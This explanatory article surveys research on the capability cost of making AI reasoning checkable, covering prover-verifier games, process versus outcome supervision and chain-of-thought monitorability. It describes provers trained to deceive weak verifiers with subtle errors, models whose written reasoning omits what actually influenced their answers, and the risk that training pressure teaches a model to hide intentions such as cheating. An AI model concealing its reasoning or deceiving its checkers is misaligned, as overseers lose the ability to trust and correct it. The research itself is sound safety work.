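# What it costs in capability to require AI systems to reason in steps people can check

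## What is required of the system, and how its cost is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. On a hard problem, it can write out intermediate steps before answering, called a chain of thought. Jason Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that asking a model for its steps improves its answers in arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had trained its o1 models to produce long chains of thought by default. Every frontier model now reasons before it answers, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models.

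People can read the reasoning text that improves an AI system's answers, and several AI safety proposals rely on this. Some would require AI systems to show reasoning that a person or a weaker model can check. Others would have developers reward good reasoning steps as well as right answers. Any such requirement restricts what training may produce, so a developer who ignored it might end up with a more capable system. Researchers have measured this difference in capability in several settings and argued about it in others, but they often define the requirement and the loss in capability differently.

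### How training rewards a model

Developers train a model to predict text, then improve its reasoning by reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the grader can be a short program. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one of their models on four attempts per problem. Algebra software compared each final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They also applied a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, a common precaution.

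That reward does not depend on the working. Suppose a shop buys five boxes of twelve pencils and sells twenty. A solution that computes 5 × 12 = 50 and then 50 − 20 = 40 makes two mistakes that cancel, and it earns full reward because 40 is the right answer. Outcome supervision trains or scores a system only on whether the final result is right. Process supervision judges the steps, whatever the result, and would mark this solution wrong at its first line. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) counted wrong final answers separately from faulty steps behind right answers, because bad reasoning that ends in the right number is harder to filter out than a wrong final answer.

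People cannot grade every step of every attempt, so developers train a second model to do it. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole solution ends in the right answer, while a process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. The versions that Uesato and colleagues built both give a score after every step, but they learn from different labels. For the ORM, every step is labeled "correct" if the finished solution reached the right answer. For the PRM, human annotators marked the first major mistake, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect.

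### Three requirements that are easy to run together

One requirement is that the system must give reasoning that others can check along with its answer. The system can still find the answer in any way, much as a published proof leaves out the scratch paper. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, and found that it was less accurate than one trained for correctness alone. They added that their design may have overstated the loss, because the same text had to serve as both working and justification. Kim and Lee separated these roles by having one model solve the problem in whatever way scores best and another rewrite its solution in checkable form.

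A different requirement is that training must reward the reasoning steps themselves. A developer can meet this requirement without ever showing the steps to a user.

The third requirement is that the reasoning take place in readable text. Whether it does depends partly on the architecture. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves upward through a stack of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through written text. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Other designs loosen this constraint by allowing latent reasoning, which is intermediate computation carried in a network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) instead of in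 written text. A network with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, can do more latent reasoning because it runs the same layers several times before writing the next token. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, wants AI companies to disclose enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge how much complex reasoning a model could do without any of it appearing in the chain of thought.

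Rewarding the steps can make the readable text less informative. When training rewards only the answer, the chain of thought is under no direct pressure to look acceptable. Korbak and colleagues argue that it may therefore contain things the model would lose reward for showing in its outputs, such as an intention to cheat. If a grader marks down every step that mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model can raise its reward either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, advises against training chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. The brief also acknowledges that process supervision might be worth having even if it makes the text less useful to monitors.

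### Legible, monitorable, faithful

"Readable" covers three properties. Legibility is how well a person or a weaker model can follow the reasoning and spot its errors. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a specified property of a model's behaviour from what the model writes or does. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

A text can have one of these without the others. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave language models a medical-diagnosis task and examined answers that the models could almost never reach without a chain of thought. They compared results with and without particular facts about the patient, and estimated that the patient's sex had influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers. The chains of thought almost never mentioned this influence,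 so a reader could follow every line without learning of it.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three properties to study. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that no one can measure it directly, because no one can yet fully interpret a network's internal computation as a reasoning process. They instead score legibility and coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. A confused argument can still get full marks for legibility. Other researchers use a proxy for faithfulness, such as how well the text predicts the model's answers to related questions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training models to reason more briefly made their text less faithful by this measure, but the models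 acknowledged biasing influences about as often as before. A result about one of the three properties therefore may not hold for another.

### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

The cost of a safety requirement matters mostly in comparison with what rivals can build. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides that comparison into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a system can be trained at an affordable cost, which Hubinger describes as whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without throwing the lead away. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do what rival systems can do, regardless of what it cost to train. Two months earlier, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had distinguished performance, cost and date. Kokotajlo's "cost"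 includes the expense of running a system as well as building it, which matters here because a model that needs more text to reach the same answer costs more each time someone uses it.

The EA Forum's entry *Alignment tax* defines the term as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), written while Jan Leike was at OpenAI, divides this cost into three kinds. A performance tax is the amount by which an aligned model scores lower than the unaligned one on some capability. Development taxes are the researcher time, computing and human feedback used for alignment. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, had cost between 5 and 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Time-to-deployment taxes are delays, which for GPT-3 came to about nine months.

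A performance tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the tax is positive, the acceptable size depends on the use. Leike thought a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive for a product whose customers can easily switch suppliers, while a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research, because they do not compete for customers.

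Kirchner and colleagues cite Leike's post for their term "legibility tax", which means the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct, compared with the same model trained only to be correct. The monitorability tax is the capability or compute given up to keep a chain of thought informative to monitors. Frontier Model Forum describes an example, without using the term, in which a developer rejects a change of algorithm that would make the model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much harder to read.

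### Three measures of cost

The simplest measure is how much accuracy a model loses under the requirement, given equal training. Researchers train two copies of the same starting model, one with the requirement and one without, and take the difference between their test scores. This difference is easy to compare across experiments, but it can make the loss look smaller than it is. When accuracy falls by 15 points, from 90 to 75 per cent, the model gives two and a half times as many wrong answers.

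Leike preferred to measure the tax as the extra compute the aligned model needs when answering to recover the lost performance. If it must always write two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it writes four attempts on a tenth of all tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent, but the extra is 30 per cent because those tasks needed one attempt anyway. This measure converts readily into money, since providers already offer a setting for reasoning effort and charge for the tokens a model uses for thinking, as *Exstill* describes.

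However, extra compute does not always restore the lost accuracy. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time reaches about 94 per cent if its attempts fail independently and a perfect checker picks between two of them. If it instead fails on the same quarter of the problems at every attempt, it stays at 75 per cent even with a thousand attempts.

That second case points to a cost that accuracy and compute don't measure well, which is that the requirement can prevent a system from learning some strategies at all. Hubinger gives an example in discussing a proposal to train an AI system to imitate people who break a question into parts and consult one another. If some hard problems can be solved only by flashes of insight that no such group can reproduce, the system will not solve them however long it trains. The limit disappears if people can always break a task they cannot do into easier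 ones. Kirchner and colleagues give the more ordinary example of recognising faces, which people do without effort though they can hardly explain in words why a face belongs to a particular person. A rule that accepts only verbal justifications would exclude that skill. This kind of cost is the hardest to measure because an experiment can count only the strategies that some system has found. An average score can also hide it if the constrained model makes up on routine problems what it loses on unusual ones.

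### How the baseline changes the verdict

The measured cost of checkability depends on which model is used for comparison. In an invented example, a base model solves 60 per cent of a set of problems. After training to be both correct and checkable it solves 75 per cent, and after the same amount of training for correctness alone it solves 90 per cent. The legibility tax is the 15-point difference between the two trained models. The checkable model still improved on the base model by 15 points, half the gain from training for correctness alone.

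The checkable model is 15 points better than the base model. Under Leike's definition of a performance tax, taken literally, that is a tax of minus 15, because his baseline is the unaligned pretrained model. Someone deciding whether to release the checkable model in place of the base model can reasonably use that figure, but a developer whose competitor will train for correctness alone has to compare the checkable model with one trained that way.

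Correctness-only training may leave the solutions readable for a while before they deteriorate. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped their correctness-only run earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. If such a point existed at 80 per cent accuracy in the invented case, stopping there would beat the checkability training by 5 points. If a separate model could rewrite the 90 per cent model's solutions in checkable form without changing the answers, the 15-point loss would come from one training method, not from checkability itself.

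The same split appears in Kim and Lee's experiment on grade-school mathematics. The base model solved 9.6 per cent of the test problems, a model trained only for correctness solved 57.0 per cent, and a model trained to be both correct and checkable solved 22.3 per cent. The checkable model more than doubled the base model's score, but it finished almost 35 percentage points behind the correctness-only model and made only about 27 per cent of that model's gain. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of the gap may have arisen because the checkable model had no room to reason before it began writing its proof.

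## Grade-school mathematics written for a weak checker: the prover-verifier experiment

Kim and Lee's comparison repeats, with small open models, an experiment that OpenAI published in July 2024. In that experiment, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large language model to write solutions to school arithmetic problems so that a model with about a thousandth of its pretraining compute could check them. People could judge these solutions as well as they could judge the starting model's. The trained model solved more problems than the starting model, but fewer than a copy trained only to get correct answers.

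### A game between a prover and a verifier

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Theorists often describe a proof as an exchange between a powerful, untrusted prover and a trusted verifier with little computing power. Anil and colleagues used neural networks for both roles and gave them yes-or-no questions. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting a "yes", whether or not that is correct. When the true answer is yes, the prover does best by sending evidence the verifier can use. When it is no, the prover can earn a reward only by deceiving the verifier, so the verifier has to learn to accept only what it can check.

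The outcome depends on the order in which the prover and verifier commit to strategies and the question is revealed, and the 2021 paper compares eight such orderings. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn what each of its messages tends to mean, so the prover does best to send messages that carry no information. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can commit to the right answer and ignore the prover. When the verifier commits first and the question arrives afterwards, in every equilibrium (a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy) an honest prover can always convince the verifier and no prover can trick it.

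The first tests used toy problems. In one, a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contained a small plus sign, and the verifier had to name its colour while looking at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the plus sign's coordinates. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. A verifier trained in the prover-verifier game still rejected the prover's false claims, while one trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted them all.

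### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues moved the game to word problems, where the prover writes out a solution with a final answer and the verifier scores it between 0 (certainly wrong) and 1 (certainly right). They call a prover checkable if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** on every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- **Soundness:** the verifier gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution that any prover from the same model family could write.

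A verifier that accepts everything can meet the first condition but not the second, and one that rejects everything does the reverse. Soundness covers only provers of the same family because the aim is to know whether one system can trust another of a given size, design and training.

"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" proves that the two conditions hold exactly at the equilibria of a game in which the verifier moves first, provided the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. No neural network meets that assumption, so the paper aims for approximate versions, in which the prover's solutions are usually correct and accepted and the verifier is seldom fooled by attacks prepared with limited training.

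### How the training works

Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had light training on human-written mathematics. The problems came from GSM, a public collection of grade-school word problems, and the researchers added 100,000 more generated with ChatGPT. They used half the problems to train the prover and the other half to train the verifier.

A single network plays two prover roles, helpful and sneaky, depending on its prompt. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt instructs it to include a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid.

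Each round begins with the verifier. It gives every solution a score V, which at this stage can be any number. Training shows it pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and adjusts it to increase

log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a correct solution that scores 2 points higher gives about 0.88. Because only differences affect the probability, a small penalty on the square of each score keeps the scores centred on zero. The verifier's labels come from final answers alone, so unlike those used to train a process reward model, they don't show which step of an incorrect solution went wrong.

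The prover trains next. It writes a batch of solutions to one problem, and the algorithm subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score to give V′. A solution fits its role if it is correct when the prover is helpful or incorrect when the prover is sneaky. An above-average solution gets a reward of V′ if it fits its role and −V′ if it does not. Solutions at or below the average get −1, whether or not their answers are correct.

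Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. If the first is correct and the second incorrect, they earn 1.5 and −0.5. The other two earn −1 each, even if both are correct. The prover therefore loses more for a correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier than for a mildly convincing incorrect one. Kirchner and colleagues designed the reward this way to put convincingness ahead of correctness.

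The researchers also tried reversing the priority, with a reward that put accuracy first. It gave the verifier's score to solutions that fitted the prover's role and a flat −2 to all others. Training went worse because the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, which a very small classifier could tell apart throughout training. A verifier trained on such solutions can score well by recognising the style without checking any arithmetic. Better tuning might have fixed this, but as tested, this reward produced a weaker verifier than the other one.

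After the prover's turn, its solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, with correct and incorrect ones in equal numbers. The verifier therefore trains on tricks that fooled it in the previous round, now labelled as mistakes. Both models restart from their original weights every round, so only the collected solutions carry over. In the main experiment, a round ended once the verifier scored the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

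### Training for the right answer alone

As a baseline, the researchers trained the same starting model without a verifier, using a program that checked only the final answer. Accuracy rose strongly, but the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. After 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

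To measure legibility, the researchers assigned solutions to 75 contractors, excluded four who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper, and never learned whether they had judged correctly. They could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate on the baseline's solutions, taken after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors.

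Part of that difference could come from the choice of problems. The researchers wanted one correct and one incorrect solution from each model to each problem, so they dropped problems where a model's solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the total in each round. A more accurate model gets more of the easy problems right every time, so those left for its judges may be harder. When the researchers broke the results down by how often the model solved each problem, they found that legibility fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where a checker is most useful.

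### Training for a weak checker

When trained with the verifier, the helpful prover grew more accurate over successive rounds, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's, and its accuracy was between that of the starting model and that of the baseline, which was trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues show these accuracies only as curves, but OpenAI says the helpful prover improved half as much as the baseline.

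The solutions became more complete as well as clearer. In one problem, a girl is three times as old as a three-year-old, her father is five times as old as she is, and the task is to find the father's age. The starting model answered with two multiplications. After five rounds of training, the prover's solution restated each fact from the problem before using it and named each quantity before calculating it. This makes a solution easier to check, but also longer, so it takes more compute to generate.

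The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler. In the first round they were often obvious, as in a solution that added 45 and 90 to get 110. A fourth-round solution, about two flatmates sharing the cost of paint, correctly added up 1,150 square feet of floor and divided by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers. Its only error was to give the quotient as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to four gallons rather than three, which made each flatmate's share $100 instead of $75.

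The verifier became harder to fool with such mistakes. The researchers trained separate provers solely to attack it, and these needed more steps to succeed as the rounds went on. Until the fifth round, two of the three kinds of attack could still defeat a verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's compute. After the first round, none of the three defeated a verifier ten times larger within 8,000 steps.

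### How weak the checker can be

The results held, and training followed much the same course, for verifiers with between a thousandth and about one sixty-third (10^(−1.8)) of the prover's pretraining compute.

At a ten-thousandth, it broke down and produced weak provers with poor legibility. One sample solution from that run opens with a plan to define "useful concepts", then treats the problem about the father's age as a question about money and concludes that somebody paid 385 dollars. This probably happened because a verifier this small cannot follow even simple arithmetic, so its scores have little to do with whether a solution is correct.

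Training failed differently when the verifier and prover were the same size. The prover became accurate but hard to read, much like the baseline, and the verifier did not become more robust between rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They could not rule out poor tuning as the cause of failure at either extreme of verifier size, because they had adjusted the mix of training data only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

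The failure at a ten-thousandth is the more worrying of the two for anyone hoping to use the method on stronger models. If the verifier stands in for a human reader, its size relative to the prover shrinks as provers grow. The experiment found a lower limit on that relative size for elementary arithmetic, but it does not show where the limit would lie for harder material.

### Limits of the evidence

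The experiment covered only grade-school math problems, which are easy and have fairly standard solutions. The contractors could probably have solved most of them with pencil and paper, so the 45-second limit substituted for a real gap in ability between reader and model. It remains untested whether legibility to a small model carries over to people who could not solve the problem at all.

The method also needs known answers, both to label solutions for the verifier and to reward the prover. That limits it to subjects where such answers exist, unless the training carries over to other subjects. The researchers thought it might carry over if the training data were varied enough, but they could not test this with a single dataset.

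The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker than the evidence on helpful ones. According to the paper's summary, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on, which suggests that the small verifier and human readers have the same weaknesses. That result comes from a pilot study with ten people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers suspect that practice or fatigue affected it. The main study, in which they randomly assigned solutions, supports only the claim that the helpful prover's solutions became more legible.

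### Why checkability cost accuracy

In this set-up, the model works out its answer in the same text that has to justify it. Trying a second method or going back over a doubtful step can help it reach the right answer, and the baseline may have been accurate partly because it solved each problem several ways. But every extra attempt gives a small verifier more to follow and more places to go wrong, so training for checkability encourages the prover to write one clean derivation without rechecking it.

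The reward adds to this by penalising correct solutions that fail to convince. Other parts of the gap may have nothing to do with legibility. The prover spent half its training learning to produce wrong solutions, and the researchers noticed that its helpful role lost accuracy at the end of each round. They thought this might be because the two roles share one network. The baseline had only one role and could train for thousands of steps without interruption, while the prover restarted every round and stopped once its sneaky role had caught up. The researchers saw no qualitative difference between rounds that stopped early and rounds that ran to a fixed length. Even so, a legibility tax is meant to compare models that had equal training, and these two did not.

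Kirchner and colleagues, who thought their own figure might be too high, suggested that one model could reason without restriction to maximise accuracy while a second turned the result into a proof people could follow. They also saw a safety advantage in this, because any training pressure on the chain of thought might teach a model to conceal its intentions, and using a second model to write the proof would avoid putting that pressure on the first model's reasoning.

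### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee put that suggestion into practice. They first changed the definition of completeness. The original definition required a prover to be correct on every problem to count as checkable, but a system can be wrong about some problems and still give sound, checkable proofs for the rest. Their definition requires only that the verifier accept every correct solution the prover gives.

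They then trained a solver only to get correct answers and froze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's working and rewrites the working for the verifier. In its "faithful" role, the translator must end with the solver's answer. In its "sneaky" role, it must argue for an incorrect answer, and its prompt includes the correct one so that it can avoid it. When the solver has made a mistake, the faithful translator loses reward if its rewrite convinces the verifier more than average. As in the OpenAI experiment, training alternates between the verifier and the translator, here for eight rounds.

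The solver and translator were both versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model with seven billion parameters, and the verifier was a version of Qwen2 with 1.5 billion. The verifier trained on 8,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of grade-school problems, and the solver and translator trained on another 8,000. On 1,024 test problems, the solver's solutions were correct 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent.

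The near-perfect match between solver and translator is less impressive than it looks, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Keeping the accuracy mostly requires copying a number. The harder question is whether the translation is easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They report that the text became shorter and more structured as training progressed.

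Their own example gives some reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the translator worked out 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it wrote the first calculation, left out the second and gave the answer as 168. The sneaky translator from the same round wrote the same steps but gave the answer as 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell the honest solution from the dishonest one. In this case training removed the step a checker most needed, although one example proves little about the average.

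The 22.3 per cent that Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached is also weaker evidence about OpenAI's method than it seems, because they used much smaller models and a different training algorithm, verifier loss and set of prompts. They also stopped the game in its fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Their checkable model gained about 27 per cent as much as the correctness-only model, whereas OpenAI's gained half as much, so the loss in capability varies a good deal with how the game is set up.

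As Kim and Lee acknowledge, the prover in the original game also had no room to reason before writing its proof. Neither team ran the natural test, which is to let a single prover think in private before writing the proof the verifier sees. If that closed most of the gap, the loss in capability would come from the lack of working space, and a second model would be unnecessary.

Separation requires training a translator and generating a second text for every answer. In Kim and Lee's set-up, the second text can be as long as the first. In Leike's terms, separation replaces a loss of accuracy with a compute tax of up to roughly 100 per cent.

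The translated proof also doesn't establish how the solver reached its answer. For Kim and Lee, "faithful" means only that the two final answers match. The translator is prompted to keep the solver's reasoning but is not rewarded for doing so, so it could replace a lucky guess with a convincing derivation. This is harmless if the reader wants to know whether 168 is correct, but a reader who wants to know what the system was trying to do still has to look at the solver's own text.

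### Whether there has to be a tax

Two papers from 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether requiring checkable reasoning must reduce capability. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied training that rewards only a correct final answer and proved that nothing in such a reward limits how far a model's reasoning can move from ordinary language. They illustrate this with a small Llama model trained on grade-school problems, whose reasoning mixed up the price of a dog and the price of grooming it. They also proved the stronger result that, whatever limit a developer sets on this drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. They take this as support for the view that it may be impossible to keep chains of thought monitorable without losing performance.

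The second proof depends heavily on its definition of drift. Drift is defined as the distance, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, between the model's distribution over reasoning and answers together and that of human writers. People sometimes give wrong answers, so their distribution leaves some probability on every wrong answer. As a model's chance of error falls towards zero, the measured distance grows without limit. A model that reasoned in plain English and never made a mistake would therefore count as having drifted infinitely far.

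Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can be entirely in the answers, but argue that it still counts. When people usually get a problem wrong, their typical reasoning leads to a wrong answer, so a model that followed that reasoning with the right answer would be using the words in a new sense. But the model could instead write the less common human reasoning that leads to the right answer, which a person could still follow. The theorem also does not establish how much reward a model loses under a given limit. Sullivan and Koller expect that to depend on the task, and think a small amount of drift may often be enough.

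*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) reports a training experiment that found no loss of capability. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 3,000 competition problems. They cut off its reasoning at a random point between 30 and 90 per cent of the way through and had a three-billion-parameter model finish it. The larger model earned a reward of 1 if the smaller one reached the right answer, and only 0.1 for reaching it itself. The researchers compared the result with a copy trained on the same problems without the reward for the smaller model's success.

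| Average accuracy (per cent) | Starting model | Rewarded for answers only | Also rewarded when a smaller model could finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 |

The model trained to be useful to a weaker one scored higher on all four tests, although two of the margins are under a point. On MATH-500 it matched the other copy's accuracy in about 40% as many training steps, though each step takes more compute because the smaller model also has to generate text. These results amount to a negative legibility tax by the definition used for the OpenAI experiment.

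However, Lee and colleagues required something easier than checkability. Their smaller model tries to finish the solution and never has to judge whether it is correct. No model plays a sneaky role, so the smaller model isn't trained to catch persuasive mistakes. It is also nearly half the size of the model it follows, a far smaller gap than the thousandfold difference in compute in OpenAI's experiment. The result suggests that writing reasoning a weaker model can continue need not reduce accuracy and may improve it. It leaves open whether the loss of accuracy returns once the weaker model must also resist deception.

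Without any such reward, the strongest models are not usually the easiest for weaker ones to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, gave two small models increasingly long portions of them, and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81 per cent, but ranked eleventh in helping the small models. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first.

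Comparing these 12 finished models cannot show how much capability is lost by making reasoning legible, because the models also differ in size, data and training method. Kimi does show that a model can be both highly accurate and useful to a weaker reader. In mathematics, the more useful reasoning was also easier to check, in that small models asked to find faulty solutions raised fewer false alarms on it. In graduate-level science, that relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the small models lacked the facts needed to check the claims. Roytburg and colleagues did no tests with people either.

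They also checked whether existing reward models favour reasoning that a weaker model can use. Two models that score whole answers and one process reward model showed almost no such preference on problems that all 12 systems had solved.

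## Grading each step of a solution: the experiments of 2022 and 2023

The claim that grading steps does not reduce capability, and may increase it, goes back to two studies of mathematics problems. In late 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that grading steps and grading answers led to nearly the same share of right answers on grade-school problems. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023) found that grading steps worked clearly better on harder problems. Researchers designed process reward models, which grade each step, to catch mistakes, not to favour reasoning that a weaker reader can use.

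### When the answer is right and the steps are wrong

The DeepMind paper includes a model's solution in which two errors cancel. Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, and the problem asks how far he was from his target. He sold 65 crates, so the answer is 55. The model wrongly added the sales to get 55, then subtracted that from 120 to get 65. It then mistook 65 for the number of crates sold, subtracted it from 120 and got the correct answer, 55.

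An outcome reward model (ORM) would learn from this solution that every step is correct. An annotator marked the step that subtracts 55 from 120 as the first mistake, so a process reward model (PRM) would learn that this step and the one after it are incorrect. The more solutions like this one there are in the training data, the more an ORM learns to give bad reasoning a high score.

### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

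Uesato and colleagues trained several solvers from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, using 7,118 problems from GSM8K for training and 1,319 for testing. The most process-based solver learned to imitate full solutions that people had written for the training problems. The most outcome-based solver was given only five worked examples, in its prompt. It generated 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle. Other solvers went through a similar cycle but trained on solutions selected by a reward model. The outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) selected from 96 whole solutions, while the process-supervised reward model (PRM) selected from 96 candidates for each next step.

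In the test, every solver again wrote 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, the researchers took the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. With one, they added up its scores for the solutions that gave each answer and took the answer with the highest total. Annotators then checked solutions to 200 correctly answered problems per model for faulty steps.

| Training of the solver | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers (per cent) | Faulty steps behind right answers (per cent) |
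|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, keeping right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Practice, keeping right answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Practice, keeping the ORM's choices | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation, then practice with the ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then practice with the PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

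The solver trained to imitate human steps got slightly more answers right than the one trained only for right answers, by 1.2 percentage points with majority voting and 1.8 with an ORM. The difference in reasoning was much larger. When an ORM selected the solutions, 12.4 per cent of the outcome-trained solver's right answers came from solutions with a faulty step, compared with 4.4 per cent for the solver that imitated human steps.

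These reasoning-error rates are rough, because annotators often disagreed about solutions that ended in the right answer. The 12.4 per cent is an average. The rate is 2.1 per cent if a step counts as faulty only when both annotators objected, and 22.8 per cent if one objection is enough. The imitator's rate ranges from 0.6 to 8.3 per cent by the same two criteria, so the two ranges overlap.

The two solvers also differed in more than the kind of supervision, since one copied people and the other practised alone. Two rows of the table avoid this problem because they show the same imitation-trained solver with different reward models. Replacing the ORM with the PRM reduced wrong answers from 14.8 to 14.1 per cent and faulty reasoning from 4.4 to 3.5 per cent. The solver with the lowest error on both measures had practised with an ORM. On these problems, then, human step labels made little difference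 to accuracy or reasoning once some kind of reward model was in use.

Uesato and colleagues suspected this was because their ORM had learned to check steps, even though it had trained only on whether final answers were right. Its scores for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 per cent of the time. They thought recognising a sound step might be easier for a model than working out the final answer itself. They warned that this effect might be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

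More recent work has found the same effect in models that reason before they judge. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used outcome labels alone to train models to judge solutions, and tested them on *PROCESSBENCH*, a collection of solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error. The training made models from several families better at finding that error. The gains were steadier in a model that already tended to check its work step by step.

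Sounder reasoning also made it more useful to let a system decline questions, a benefit that the accuracy figures leave out. A system's reward model can pick out the questions it is likely to get wrong. By declining 30 per cent of questions, the imitation-trained solver with a PRM cut its error rate about fivefold, from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent. The solver trained only for right answers cut its error rate about threefold. Uesato and colleagues thought this might be because a reward model can judge its confidence better when the steps are reliable, but they had not tested that explanation.

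### The price of the labels

Outcome supervision required far less labeling. A final answer takes one to four tokens per question, while a written solution takes hundreds. To train its process reward model, DeepMind also needed people who could judge mathematical reasoning. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed its qualification test, and DeepMind later discarded the work of four of them because they disagreed too often with the others. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

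Because they had so little data, the researchers started the PRM from the weights of the trained ORM. The PRM had therefore learned from outcome labels too, so the experiment measured what a small number of step labels added to outcome supervision and left the effect of a large number untested.

### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

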